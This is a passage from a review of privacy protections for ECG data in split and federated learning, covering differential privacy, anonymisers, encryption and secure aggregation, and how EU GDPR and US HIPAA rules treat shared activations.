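Akyol and colleagues recommend ε = 4 for clinical use, but the scores at ε = 1 are the same, so a hospital that accepted an AUC of 0.610 could have much stronger privacy with no loss in AUC. They explain that the scores plateau because, below a certain ε, the noise overwhelms the gradient and the network produces roughly the average ECG whatever it receives. That would also explain why two different designs got identical scores.

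Their guarantee covers one recording, which here is nearly the same as one patient, because most people in PTB-XL have only one ECG. The smallest simulated hospital had 27 normal ECGs to train on, and the largest had 2,045. Hiding one recording among 27 takes far more noise, relative to the signal, than hiding one among 2,045.

Sorting heartbeats into known classes seems to tolerate noise better. *Differentially Private ECG Heartbeat Classification*, by Santos, Brito and Machado, reports 90% accuracy at ε = 5 in telling normal beats from those of people who had had a heart attack. In a second test, with three classes, the model classified the largest class well from ε = 0.5 upwards but missed many beats of the hardest class at every privacy level. Rare beats supply few gradients, so the same noise affects them more. They may also need protection most, since Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's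 attack on federated gradients recovered unusual inputs first.

Santos and colleagues protect single heartbeats, so their ε of 5 is not a limit on what an attacker could learn about a patient.

The largest ECG study of this kind, *Federated Learning and Differential Privacy Techniques on Multi-hospital Population-scale Electrocardiogram Data* (Agrawal, Kalmady and colleagues, 2024), is less encouraging. It used 1,565,849 ECGs from 243,128 patients at seven hospitals in Alberta. The privacy guarantee covers a single ECG, and patients had more than six on average. According to Santos and colleagues, the model needed an ε of at least 1,000 to match one trained without noise, which is too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. Akyol and colleagues, however, cite the same study in support of ε = 4 and give its AUC as about 0.81. Both accounts could be right if the model still worked at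 ε = 4 but performed much worse than the one trained without noise.

Some developers accept a weak guarantee. *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) reports an ε of about 13.4, which corresponds to a factor of e^13.4, or about 660,000. The paper describes this as a choice to put usefulness first.

Noise interferes more as training progresses, because the true gradient shrinks as the model approaches its best weights while the noise does not, so the noise eventually dominates. In *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, Ren and Zhang (2026) derive an upper bound on the gap in the final loss that grows with the amount of noise and does not vanish with more training. They propose adding noise only at right angles to the true gradient, and in proportion to it, so that each step still moves in a direction that lowers the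 loss. They report a better balance of privacy and accuracy on photographs and chest X-rays. Their method aims to stop reconstruction, but a hospital that used it would give up the formal guarantee of differential privacy.

### Altering the ECG before sharing it

An anonymiser changes the ECG itself, so that everything computed from it afterwards, including activations, starts from the altered signal. REAN, published by Ki and colleagues in July 2026, adds a small correction to every sample:

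x̂ = x + 0.08 · tanh(δ(x)).

Here δ is a neural network. The tanh function keeps each corrected value within 0.08 of the original, on a scale where each eight-second stretch runs from 0 to 1. Using four fixed classifiers, the researchers trained δ to keep the arrhythmia classifier accurate, make the classifiers for identity, sex and age fail, and change the signal as little as possible.

Against those classifiers it worked almost perfectly. Recognition among 186 people fell from 96.4% to zero, while accuracy on arrhythmias fell only from 97.8% to 97.4%. Ki and colleagues then tried attackers that REAN had not been trained against:

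| Attack | Right person | Right sex | Right age group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ECGs | 96.4% | 97.4% | 97.6% |
| REAN, original attackers | 0.0% | 14.2% | 4.4% |
| REAN, a different network (ResNet) | 9.2% | 58.0% | 42.2% |
| REAN, retrained with 20% altered ECGs | 59.0% | 61.4% | 67.2% |
| REAN, retrained on altered ECGs only | 88.6% | 93.8% | 84.0% |
| Guessing | 0.5% | 50% | 20% |

An attacker who retrains on altered ECGs therefore recovers most of what REAN hid. Even the original attackers could infer sex, because their classifier is right only 14.2% of the time, so reversing its answers would make it right 85.8% of the time.

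Full retraining requires the attacker to have altered ECGs labelled with the right people, which is why Ki and colleagues call it a worst case. Anyone with a copy of the anonymiser can make these by running it on named ECGs. A linkage attacker already has named ECGs, and a hospital consortium would have to give the anonymiser to every member. Ki and colleagues describe REAN as practical obfuscation, not irreversible anonymisation, and say that formal control of the leak would require randomness.

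The diagnostic results also call for caution, because the 97.4% was measured with the same classifier used to train REAN, which covers only four types of rhythm. It is unknown whether a cardiologist or a model that detects weak heart pumping would do as well on the altered ECGs.

The University of Kansas method, PP-VAE, mainly hides age, sex and other demographic traits. HospiMedica's *Privacy-Preserving AI Protects Sensitive Information in ECG Data* describes it as a variational autoencoder with adversarial training. The autoencoder compresses the ECG into a short list of numbers, with some randomness, and rebuilds a signal from them. In adversarial training, a second network learns to predict the patient's traits, while the autoencoder learns to make those predictions fail. Lynch reports that predictions of thickened heart muscle and of death within five years remained useful with PP-VAE.

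When Ki and colleagues tested PP-VAE on heart rhythms, recognition fell to 0.4%, but accuracy on arrhythmias also fell, to 11%. The test puts PP-VAE at a disadvantage because the method produces a single representative beat, which discards the rhythm the test depends on. Still, the result shows that an anonymiser can preserve the information needed for one diagnosis while destroying what another needs, so a hospital has to know in advance what the data will be used for. The retraining test covered only REAN, so it is unknown how much a retrained attacker could recover from PP-VAE's output.

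Other anonymisers failed even against recognition networks that had not been retrained. PrivECG, from 2023, left recognition at 96.6% in the same comparison. Another method hid identity from its own recognition network, but an independent network still identified the right person 88.2% of the time.

### Computing on encrypted activations

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it cannot read. If E is the encryption, and the server can combine encrypted values with an operation ⊕ that matches addition, then

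E(x) ⊕ E(y) = E(x + y).

A toy version of homomorphic encryption encrypts x as 2 to the power x. The numbers 3 and 4 become 8 and 16. The server multiplies these to get 128, which is 2 to the power 7. It has therefore added 3 and 4 using only their encrypted forms. Anyone could decrypt this toy version, so real schemes use secret keys and randomness.

ECG researchers have used the CKKS encryption scheme, which can add and multiply encrypted lists of decimal numbers. Each multiplication adds a little error, so the server can do only a limited number of them before the result becomes unreadable. The scheme suits fully connected layers, which consist of products and sums, but not ReLU, max pooling or softmax, which need comparisons or exponentials.

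Nguyen and colleagues therefore gave the server only one fully connected layer in their U-shaped heartbeat network. Training works as it usually does in a U-shaped network, except that the hospital encrypts its activations before sending them. The server then computes five encrypted scores for each beat, which only the hospital can decrypt.

Encrypting the activations does not protect them if the server can compute them from other messages. In *Split Ways*, an earlier protocol by Khan and colleagues, the hospital sends two unencrypted gradients, one for the scores and one for the server's weights. For a fully connected layer, the weight gradient is the score gradient multiplied by the activations. With five classes and a batch of five beats, the score gradients form a square matrix that the server can usually invert, and multiplying the weight gradient by this inverse gives the activations.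 Nguyen and colleagues carried out this attack by having the server request a batch size of five, and recovered activations very close to the real ones.

The corrected protocol no longer sends the weight gradient. It still sends the score gradient unencrypted, so the server may be able to work out which heartbeats share a diagnosis, even though it cannot see them.

The cost in 2023 was enormous. These figures are for one epoch with four recordings per batch:

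| Data | Method | Accuracy | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH | No encryption | 88.06% | 9 seconds | 0.033 Gb |
| MIT-BIH | *Split Ways* | 85.31% | 14 hours | 37,840 Gb |
| MIT-BIH | Nguyen and colleagues | 83.49% | 2.3 hours | 240 Gb |
| PTB-XL | No encryption | 67.68% | 16 seconds | 0.317 Gb |
| PTB-XL | *Split Ways* | 65.42% | 20 hours | 115,640 Gb |
| PTB-XL | Nguyen and colleagues | 58.71% | 28 hours | 2,625 Gb |

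At that rate, the ten epochs on PTB-XL would take more than 11 days instead of under three minutes. Larger batches sped up training but lowered accuracy. With 64 heartbeats per batch, an epoch on MIT-BIH took about 16 minutes, and accuracy fell to 62.08%.

Encryption has since become more practical for some tasks. Federated learning requires less computation on encrypted data because the server only has to average the hospitals' updates. In *federated learning with homomorphic encryption* (2026), ECG simulations reached up to 99% accuracy. Encryption added 30% overhead when the hospitals held the same kind of data on different patients, and 456% when they held different data about the same patients.

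*TL++* (2026) describes the computation for training deep split networks over many steps as substantial, even when only the server's part runs on encrypted data. Classifying new data with a trained network takes less computation because the server makes one pass and updates nothing. *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration* (2026) runs the later stages of the image network VGG16 on encrypted activations. The network had to change to suit the encryption, for example by using average pooling, which needs only sums.

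An alternative is to split the work between two servers. In *Split Happens* (2025), the hospital disguises its activations and divides the labels into random-looking shares, so neither server can read them alone. The method, called function secret sharing, relies on the servers not pooling their data.

Encryption does not limit what the finished model reveals. Once someone can query it, membership inference works as it would on a model trained without encryption.

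### Adding up updates without reading them

Secure aggregation gives a federated server the sum of the hospitals' updates and hides the individual ones. Suppose three hospitals want to send the numbers 5, 2 and 8. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts:

- The first and second hospitals agree on 10, the first and third on −4, and the second and third on 6.
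- The first hospital sends 5 + 10 − 4 = 11.
- The second sends 2 − 10 + 6 = −2.
- The third sends 8 + 4 − 6 = 6.

The server adds 11, −2 and 6 to get 15, the same total as 5 + 2 + 8, because the secret numbers cancel. Real protocols do this for every weight in the model and draw the secret numbers from a range so large that a masked value reveals nothing. They also need a way to remove the secret numbers of a hospital that drops out. Akyol and colleagues, who did not use secure aggregation, point to a protocol in which a large enough group of the remaining participants can remove them together.

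Combining the hospitals' updates before the server sees them makes it harder to reconstruct any one hospital's data. This protects less when few hospitals take part, because if all but one share their updates with the server, it can subtract them from the total to recover the last one's. The combined update can also leak information, and each hospital still receives the full model.

Secure aggregation also lets hospitals add less noise, according to *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction*. Each hospital must add enough noise to protect itself alone if the server can read every update, but if the server sees only the sum, the hospitals' combined noise protects each of them. With ten hospitals adding equal amounts, the total noise in the sum would be about a third as large for the same ε, provided the hospitals don't reveal their own noise to the server.

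A trusted server can add the noise to the sum of the updates. *Privacy-Aware Federated nnU-Net for ECG Page Digitization* (2025), which concerns pictures of printed ECGs, does this and applies its privacy guarantee to each user rather than each recording. If each user is a hospital, the guarantee covers everything the hospital contributed, including all of a patient's recordings there. This method protects against people who obtain the model, but not against a server that reads the updates before adding the noise.

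*TL++* notes that secure aggregation does not protect the activations in split learning. A federated server needs only the sum of the updates, but a split-learning server has to classify each heartbeat separately, which it cannot do from the sum of several patients' activations.

### The methods compared

| Method | Adversary it stops | Remaining risk | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper cut | None reliably | The most similar channel still has a correlation of 0.69 after eight layers | More computing for the hospital; lower accuracy |
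| Distance-correlation penalty | Someone who only looks at the activations | A trained decoder may still recover the input | Lower accuracy, especially in shallow networks |
| Random projection | Weakens reconstruction by an honest-but-curious server | Partial reconstruction; diagnoses stay visible; no ECG tests | 0.5% to 13.7% of accuracy on images; less traffic |
| Noise on activations | Any server, up to the limit set by ε | Many beats per patient and repeated sending weaken the limit | Accuracy fell from 98.9% to about 50% at ε = 1 |
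| Noise during training | Server, other hospitals and outsiders, up to the limit set by ε | The limit often covers one beat or recording, and ε is often large | AUC fell from 0.741 to 0.610 at ε = 4; rare classes suffer most |
| REAN | Recognition models trained on ordinary ECGs | A retrained attacker recognised 88.6% | Little for four rhythm types; unknown for other diagnoses |
| PP-VAE | Models that estimate age, sex and other traits | No published result for a retrained attacker | Loses the heart's rhythm |
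| Homomorphic encryption | A server that tries to read activations or updates | Unencrypted gradients; the finished model | About 950 to 6,400 times the training time in the 2023 split-learning tests; 30% to 456% extra in federated simulations |
| Secure aggregation | A server that tries to read one hospital's update | Collusion; leaks from the sum and the finished model; no use for activations | Extra messages, and a way to handle dropouts |

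## When shared activations are personal data under European law

European data protection law covers personal data but not anonymous data. The same activations can be personal data for the hospital that sends them and anonymous for the company that receives them, because their status depends on whether the party holding them could identify the patient. The hospital almost always could identify the patient, so it keeps its legal duties even if the company has none.

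### Personal, pseudonymised and anonymous data

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", meaning a human being rather than a company. A person is identifiable if the holder of the data, or someone else, has a means of identifying them and is reasonably likely to use it. This likelihood depends on factors such as cost, time and the available technology.

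Data are pseudonymised when nobody can tie them to a person without additional information, which the holder must keep separately and protect. A hospital pseudonymises its ECGs when it replaces each name with a code and stores the list that links codes to names separately and securely. Anonymous data do not relate to an identified or identifiable person, and the GDPR does not apply to them.

Most duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. If a hospital hires a cloud company to run the server in split learning, the hospital is normally the controller and the company is its processor.

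### Always health data, only sometimes biometric data

An ECG that is personal data is also health data. The GDPR defines health data as personal data about someone's physical or mental health that reveal their health status, and its preamble lists the results of examining a body part and information from a medical device as examples. Even a normal ECG counts, since it shows that the heart is working normally. Activations that a server can turn into a diagnosis also reveal health status.

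Biometric data have to meet three conditions:

1. They concern a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.
2. They result from specific technical processing.
3. They allow or confirm the unique identification of that person.

Biometric data get special protection only if someone processes them to uniquely identify a person. Similarly, under the preamble, photographs count as biometric data only when someone processes them with technology that allows unique identification.

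An ordinary ECG in a patient's file is therefore not specially protected biometric data. An embedding that a smartwatch uses to check who is wearing it meets all the conditions. The activations of a heartbeat classifier meet the first two, but nobody has published a test of whether they can identify a person, and the hospital does not send them for that purpose. The purpose would change if the server's operator began using them to recognise patients.

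The distinction matters little to a hospital, because health data have the same special protection. It matters more to a company that keeps only embeddings for recognition and argues that they are not health data. But Macierzanka and colleagues found that the distance between a person's ECG embeddings predicts death, which weakens that argument.

### The argument that activations are personal data

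The argument has three premises:

1. The hospital computes each set of activations from one patient's recording.
2. The activations relate to that patient.
3. Someone can identify the patient from them by means reasonably likely to be used.

If all three are true, the activations are personal data, at least for whoever has those means.

The first premise is true of split learning by design. It is not true of a federated update, which combines many patients' recordings.

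The second premise is hard to deny. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Under its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. Activations describe a patient's heartbeat, so they relate to the patient through their content. A human reader sees only a list of numbers, but the EDPB accepts that revealing the link may take some processing.

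The third premise is the disputed one, and it depends partly on what "identify" means. For the EDPB, identifying a person means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without knowing their name. One of its examples is an advertising company that recognises people across websites by their device settings and decides which adverts each of them sees, without ever learning their names.

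Identification in the legal sense is broader than re-identification as medical researchers use the word, because recognising a person's pattern without knowing their name could count. If a watch company recognised an unnamed customer's heartbeat and charged that customer more because the heart looked unhealthy, it would have identified the customer in the legal sense.

The third premise is clearly true for the hospital. It holds the patients' names and could match activations to patients by running its stored recordings through the same layers. It is harder to tell whether the recipient could identify anyone.

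### What the Court of Justice decided

The leading case arose from the forced sale of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, arranged the sale and later invited the former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the auditing company Deloitte. Each comment had a random code in place of a name, and only the SRB could link the codes to people.

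Some of the commenters complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, sided with them, arguing that pseudonymised data are always personal data because information that identifies the person still exists somewhere.

In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument. Pseudonymised comments could be anonymous for Deloitte if it could not undo the protective measures and if those measures actually prevented it from working out who wrote a comment by other means, such as cross-checking with other information. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the courts interpret its matching provisions the same way as the GDPR's. In *Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection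 Law*, Chiara (2025) calls this a relative approach because the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another.

The second condition is harder to meet with activations than with the SRB's codes. Activations contain part of the heartbeat, which may itself identify the patient even after the name and code are removed. The SRB's codes were random and contained no information about the person, so Deloitte could not use them to identify anyone without the SRB's list.

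The ruling also limits what a hospital can gain by pseudonymising its data. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, if a recipient might pass the data to a third party, and nobody can rule out that the third party has reasonable means of identifying people, the data are personal for that transfer and for the third party's use of them.

The SRB also lost on the original complaint. The court's press release, *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), explains that the duty to inform people about the recipients of their data applies when the controller collects the data. At that point the comments were personal data for the SRB, so it made no difference whether they were later anonymous for Deloitte. The same reasoning would require a hospital to tell patients about the company that runs its server, even if the company could never identify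 them.

### Three criteria for anonymity

The EDPB's draft replaces guidance from 2014, and Lewis Silkin's *Schrödinger's data* (2026) reports that the public could comment on it until 30 October 2026. It sets three criteria. Data that pass all three can safely count as anonymous, while a failure on one calls for further analysis. The draft's tests are general, so the last two columns apply them to the heartbeat network and to a federated update:

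| Criterion | Data pass if | Activations of single heartbeats | Update summed over 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | No unique combination of values relates to a single person | Fail: 512 decimal numbers will almost never repeat | Probably pass: there are no individual records |
| No Linkage | Nobody can match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to the same person's record elsewhere | Uncertain: depends on how much of the personal pattern remains | Probably pass: there are no individual records |
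| No Inference | Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person | Uncertain: a diagnosis counts if someone can tie it to a person | Depends on how much one patient changed the update |

The definition of linkage comes from *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard*, by the law firm William Fry. Most detailed medical data would fail the first criterion. In an EDPB example described in PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data*, five patient records with sex, date of birth, postcode and diagnosis fail because every combination is unique.

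The EDPB suggests that records of a physiological state may pass the linkage test if many patients have similar values and the state varies over time. This describes heart rate quite well, but not the shape of an ECG, which Scagnetto's model could often recognise even after five years.

A hospital can apply the criteria in two ways. Under the simplified approach, it ignores differences in what holders know and can do, and asks whether anyone could identify a patient. This cautious approach may lead the hospital to treat data as personal when the law does not require it. Under the contextual approach, it considers each relevant holder separately. The EDPB suggests starting with the simplified approach and turning to the contextual one if a possible attack is found. A complainant cannot use the simplified approach to prove that data are personal, so showing that an attack is possible in theory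 would not be enough.

The EDPB treats a dataset as anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for every person in it. If an attack could identify even one patient, the whole dataset can become personal data unless the hospital handles that patient's records separately. This standard is hard to meet with ECGs because some people are far easier to recognise than others.

The attacker must also have some way of knowing which results are right. In one of the EDPB's examples, someone tries to infer the salaries of all employees in a large organisation and gets one right, but can only guess which one, so the attack does not count as successful. An attacker matching ECGs can do better than guess, because Macierzanka and colleagues' model could identify the matches most likely to be right, at least when the person searched for was in the data.

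### A cloud company that holds no ECGs

Suppose a hospital sends activations from the first two layers of the heartbeat network to a cloud company that has no ECGs of its own. If the company runs the server on the hospital's behalf, the EDPB would judge the data from the hospital's perspective. The activations would then be personal data for the company too, even if it could not identify any patient. The EDPB reasons that controllers could otherwise escape the GDPR by outsourcing the work.

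The company might dispute this by citing the Court of Justice of the European Union, which reasoned that some duties cannot fall on an organisation that has no way of identifying the person. But the court's example was the duty to give people information, which requires knowing who they are. A processor can keep data secure and follow the hospital's instructions without knowing whose data they are, so the EDPB's position seems compatible with the ruling, though the final decision rests with the courts.

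The answer could be different if the company acts independently, for example by using the activations to develop its own product. The EDPB gives the similar example of a hospital that sends patient records without names to an independent research institute. In that case, whether the records are personal data is assessed from the institute's perspective.

To identify a patient, the independent company would need a named ECG to compare with the activations. It could train a decoder on public recordings, but those would not give it any names. It would have to get named ECGs from a hospital, a watch company or the patients themselves. If that is unrealistic, the activations could well be anonymous for the company.

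The company's lack of expertise would not be a good enough reason to treat the activations as anonymous. The UK's motivated intruder test assumes an attacker with no specialist knowledge, but the EDPB also considers what a recipient could do by hiring a specialist. It warns against relying on a recipient's lack of motive, and it gives a contractual promise not to identify anyone less weight than a legal ban. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper.

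The conclusion would change if the company bought a smartwatch business, or was likely to pass the activations to someone with named ECGs. The hospital's security also matters. In another EDPB example, a media company removes identifying details from information before sharing it, but keeps the originals on poorly protected servers. Hackers could plausibly obtain both versions, so the shared version is not anonymous from their perspective. A hospital with a poorly protected ECG archive would have the same problem.

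Anonymity is much harder to argue after training, when the hospital uses the network to diagnose a new patient, because the EDPB lists data clearly used to evaluate or treat a specific individual among the obvious cases of personal data. The company may not know the patient's name, but its server's output affects that patient's care.

### A partner hospital with some of the same patients

Now suppose that a second hospital runs the server, and that 200 of the first hospital's 10,000 patients have also had an ECG there. The second hospital has the named recordings that the cloud company lacked. If the hospitals share the client's layers, it can run its own ECGs through them and compare the results with the activations it receives, without reconstructing anything.

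Nobody has measured how well this matching would work. The partner would also have to tell true matches from false ones, which is difficult when most of its patients are not in the data. But it may know from referral letters which patients the two hospitals share, which would greatly narrow the search.

The first hospital could call the activations anonymous for its partner only if the risk was insignificant for all 200 shared patients. No published evidence shows this, so it is safer to treat the activations as personal data for both hospitals.

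An agreement between the hospitals not to match patients would help, but the EDPB would not treat it as a legal prohibition. A law against re-identification would count for more because the EDPB generally assumes that people obey the law unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that they will not. That evidence could include weak enforcement or earlier breaches in similar situations.

Because of the overlap between the hospitals, the activations would also indirectly become personal data for the independent cloud company if it were reasonably likely to pass them to the partner.

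### A combined update from 10,000 patients

In the third case, five hospitals, each with 2,000 patients, take part in federated learning, and the server receives only the sum of their updates. The EDPB considers people less likely to be identified from statistics such as averages, depending on how much data went into them. A sum over 10,000 patients is therefore much easier to defend as anonymous than a set of activations, but the number of patients alone is not enough to show that it is anonymous.

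The EDPB gives an example of how totals can reveal one person's data. A company pays its six engineers €550,000 in total, and an internal report shows that five of them earn €480,000 together, so anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. Similarly, if four of the five hospitals using secure aggregation collude with the server, they could work out the fifth hospital's update, although that update would still combine data from 2,000 patients.

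Subtraction could expose a single patient if the hospitals repeated a training step. Suppose they compute a gradient from all 10,000 patients, and one patient then withdraws. They go back to the same starting weights and compute it again from the other 9,999. For one of the weights, the average gradient is 0.2000 the first time and 0.1999 the second. The patient's contribution was

10,000 × 0.2000 − 9,999 × 0.1999 ≈ 1.2.

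Doing this for every weight would give the server the patient's whole gradient, which is the starting point for a reconstruction attack. Normal training does not return to the same weights, but hospitals that restart training after a withdrawal should avoid creating such a pair.

The No Inference criterion depends on a similar comparison. The EDPB suggests producing the shared data twice, once with a person's records and once without them. If someone can draw a conclusion about the person only from the first version, the data relate to that person. Askari and Golnari made much the same comparison by training classifiers with and without each patient's chest X-ray.

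Differential privacy limits how far two such versions can differ, so it could provide good evidence of anonymity. But the EDPB treats a record as everything in the data that the holder knows to relate to one individual, so the hospitals would need a guarantee that covers each patient's whole record, not just single heartbeats.

A model can learn something about patients in general without violating the criterion. In one of the EDPB's examples, a bank learns from old loans that people with certain attributes often fail to repay, and applies this to a new customer. The old data do not become personal data about the new customer. Similarly, a model may learn that a certain wave shape often goes with heart failure and then detect heart failure in a new patient. That alone does not make the model personal data about the people it was trained on.

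The finished model needs its own assessment. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the EDPB considers that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To count as anonymous, the model must pose an insignificant risk both of someone extracting training data from the model itself and of someone obtaining them through queries. Under the 2026 draft, membership inference may also be a violation. In the draft's example, a dataset reveals that someone called Alex belongs to a rowing club. Learning that a patient was in a heart-failure study is the same kind of disclosure.

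### What the hospitals have to do

Because the recordings and activations are personal data for the hospital that produces them, it has duties in all three cases.

The hospital needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR and an exception to the ban on processing health data in Article 9. The exceptions include explicit consent, medical diagnosis and scientific research under EU or national law with suitable safeguards. Public hospitals may be unable to use "legitimate interests" as their legal basis, because public authorities cannot rely on it for their official tasks. Research counts as compatible with the purpose for which a hospital first recorded an ECG, provided it has the required safeguards. Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions* reports that the EDPB has drafted guidance on what counts as scientific research. Anonymising data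 also needs a legal basis, but the EDPB presumes that the existing one covers it if the activity and purpose stay the same.

Patients have a right to know who will receive their data, or at least what kinds of recipient. The hospital should not describe activations as "anonymous" or "de-identified" if someone could still identify the patients.

A hospital that hires a company to run the server needs a contract that limits what the company may do with the data. Hospitals that plan a project together may be joint controllers, in which case they must agree who is responsible for what. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) points to an earlier ruling that an organisation can be a joint controller of data it cannot access. A hospital in a federated project could therefore share responsibility for recordings that never leave another hospital.

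Article 35 requires a written impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk, which explicitly includes large-scale processing of health data. For split learning, a useful assessment would test whether someone could recognise patients from the actual activations at the chosen cut layer.

If the server is outside the European Economic Area, the hospital needs a recognised basis for the transfer, such as a European Commission decision that the country protects data adequately, or standard contractual clauses. It is less clear how these rules apply when the data are personal for the hospital but anonymous for the foreign recipient.

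If a patient asks for a copy or deletion of their activations, a server operator that acts as a controller may be unable to tell which ones are theirs. Article 11 of the GDPR generally excuses the operator from fulfilling such requests unless the patient supplies information that makes identification possible. The patient could perhaps do so by sending a new ECG. If the operator could then find the matching activations, that would also be evidence that the activations are not anonymous.

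### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space is a 2025 EU regulation that will give researchers and companies another way to use health records. Most of its rules on research use apply from March 2029. Hospitals and other holders of health data will have to make the data available for approved purposes, which include training and testing algorithms. Applicants will need a permit from a national health data access body, and patients will be able to opt out.

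Permit holders work on the data inside a secure computing environment and can take out only non-personal data. This could make split learning unnecessary for some projects, since a researcher could train on several hospitals' ECGs in one place. Projects that still train across several environments could not take activations out as an ordinary download if those activations count as personal data. The same condition would apply to models and updates.

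The regulation also forbids permit holders from re-identifying patients or using the data for decisions that harm them, such as refusing insurance. The legal ban on re-identification should carry more weight than a contractual promise when a hospital judges which means of identification are reasonably likely to be used.

### The Digital Omnibus

The definition of personal data may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the proposal would have established that data that could be used to identify someone are not necessarily personal. That would have made it easier for a server operator to argue that activations are anonymous. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected, and the supervisor warned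 that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed on its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. It kept the existing definition and added wording on pseudonymisation. White reports that it also supports new safeguards that would allow training AI models on sensitive data, which could matter more to hospitals than the definition. Rudl (2026) criticises this position in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* for opening personal data to AI training at the expense of privacy.

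None of this is law yet. The European Parliament had not agreed on its position by late October, and it must do so before it can begin negotiating a final text with the Council. In *Ranking* (2026), the privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments that members of Parliament had proposed to the package's data protection and online privacy rules.

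## How United States health privacy rules treat shared activations

US law protects health data differently depending on who holds them. The main federal rule applies to hospitals but not to most smartwatch companies, and it stops covering a hospital's data once the hospital de-identifies them by one of two methods. The rule's wording leaves it unclear whether an ECG without a name counts as de-identified. Researchers usually treat it as de-identified, but the US health department does not appear to have settled the question.

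### Whom the rule binds

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) dealt mainly with health insurance. As the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains, the act also required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to write privacy standards if Congress did not pass a health privacy law by a deadline. This requirement led to the HIPAA Privacy Rule.

The rule binds "covered entities": health plans, clearinghouses that process billing data, and health care providers that electronically send certain standard transactions, such as insurance claims. It also binds their business associates, the outside companies that handle patients' data for them. Life insurers, employers and most makers of watches and apps fall into neither group, although they are among the organisations with the most to gain from a leaked ECG.

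Protected health information is information about a person's health, care or payment for care that identifies the person or could reasonably be used to identify them. An ECG in a patient's file qualifies. According to HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012), a health plan's report that states only the average age of its members does not qualify.

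HHS published amendments to the Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026, and they take effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Hellman (2026), in *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*, reports that the amendments mostly concern patients' access to their records and the coordination of care, and that they adopt much of a January 2021 proposal. That proposal did not change the two de-identification methods.

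### Safe Harbor and Expert Determination

The text of both methods is in the government's online edition of its regulations, under the heading *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*. To use Safe Harbor, a hospital must remove 18 kinds of identifier that belong to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members:

- names, telephone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and IP addresses;
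- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers;
- vehicle identifiers and device identifiers, including serial numbers;
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code (postcode) if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover;
- all parts of dates except the year, and ages over 89;
- biometric identifiers, "including finger and voice prints";
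- full-face photographs and comparable images;
- "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code".

The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that someone could use what remains to identify a patient.

Under Expert Determination, a person with suitable statistical knowledge decides whether there is a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, either alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the analysis. HHS does not set a numerical threshold for "very small" or require the expert to hold a particular degree.

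The Privacy Rule no longer covers data that pass either method, so it does not stop a recipient from trying to re-identify them. *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) describes the purpose of de-identification as legal rather than technical. HHS accepts that some risk remains. In Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, Deven McGraw, then a senior privacy official at HHS, argues that the standard never aimed for zero risk and that there are few known cases of anyone re-identifying properly de-identified data.

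### Does an ECG belong on the list?

An ECG file often contains the patient's name and record number, the date and the machine's serial number. A hospital can delete these, and activations do not contain them. It is harder to decide whether the heartbeat itself is a biometric identifier or another unique characteristic, because the regulation does not define "biometric identifier" and HHS's guidance does not mention ECGs.

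Hallaj and colleagues report that researchers do not usually count ECG data as protected health information, though institutions can differ on what the term covers. Several arguments support this practice. Hospitals record ECGs to diagnose illness, whereas people take finger and voice prints to recognise someone. Few people outside health care have an ECG labelled with a name to compare with a shared one, and HHS rates laboratory results as lower-risk for the same reason. ECGs also change with age and disease. Hallaj and colleagues say the same of retinal photographs, which the American Academy of Ophthalmology advises researchers not to treat as biometric identifiers. Finally, if ECGs were on Safe Harbor's list of identifiers, no hospital could use Safe Harbor for any ECG dataset.

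The list weakens the first two arguments. It includes full-face photographs regardless of why they were taken, so an identifier need not be made for recognition. It also includes fingerprints, even though a fingerprint can't be used to name someone without a named print to compare it with. The argument based on change over time is weaker than it was in 2012, because models can now recognise many patients years later.

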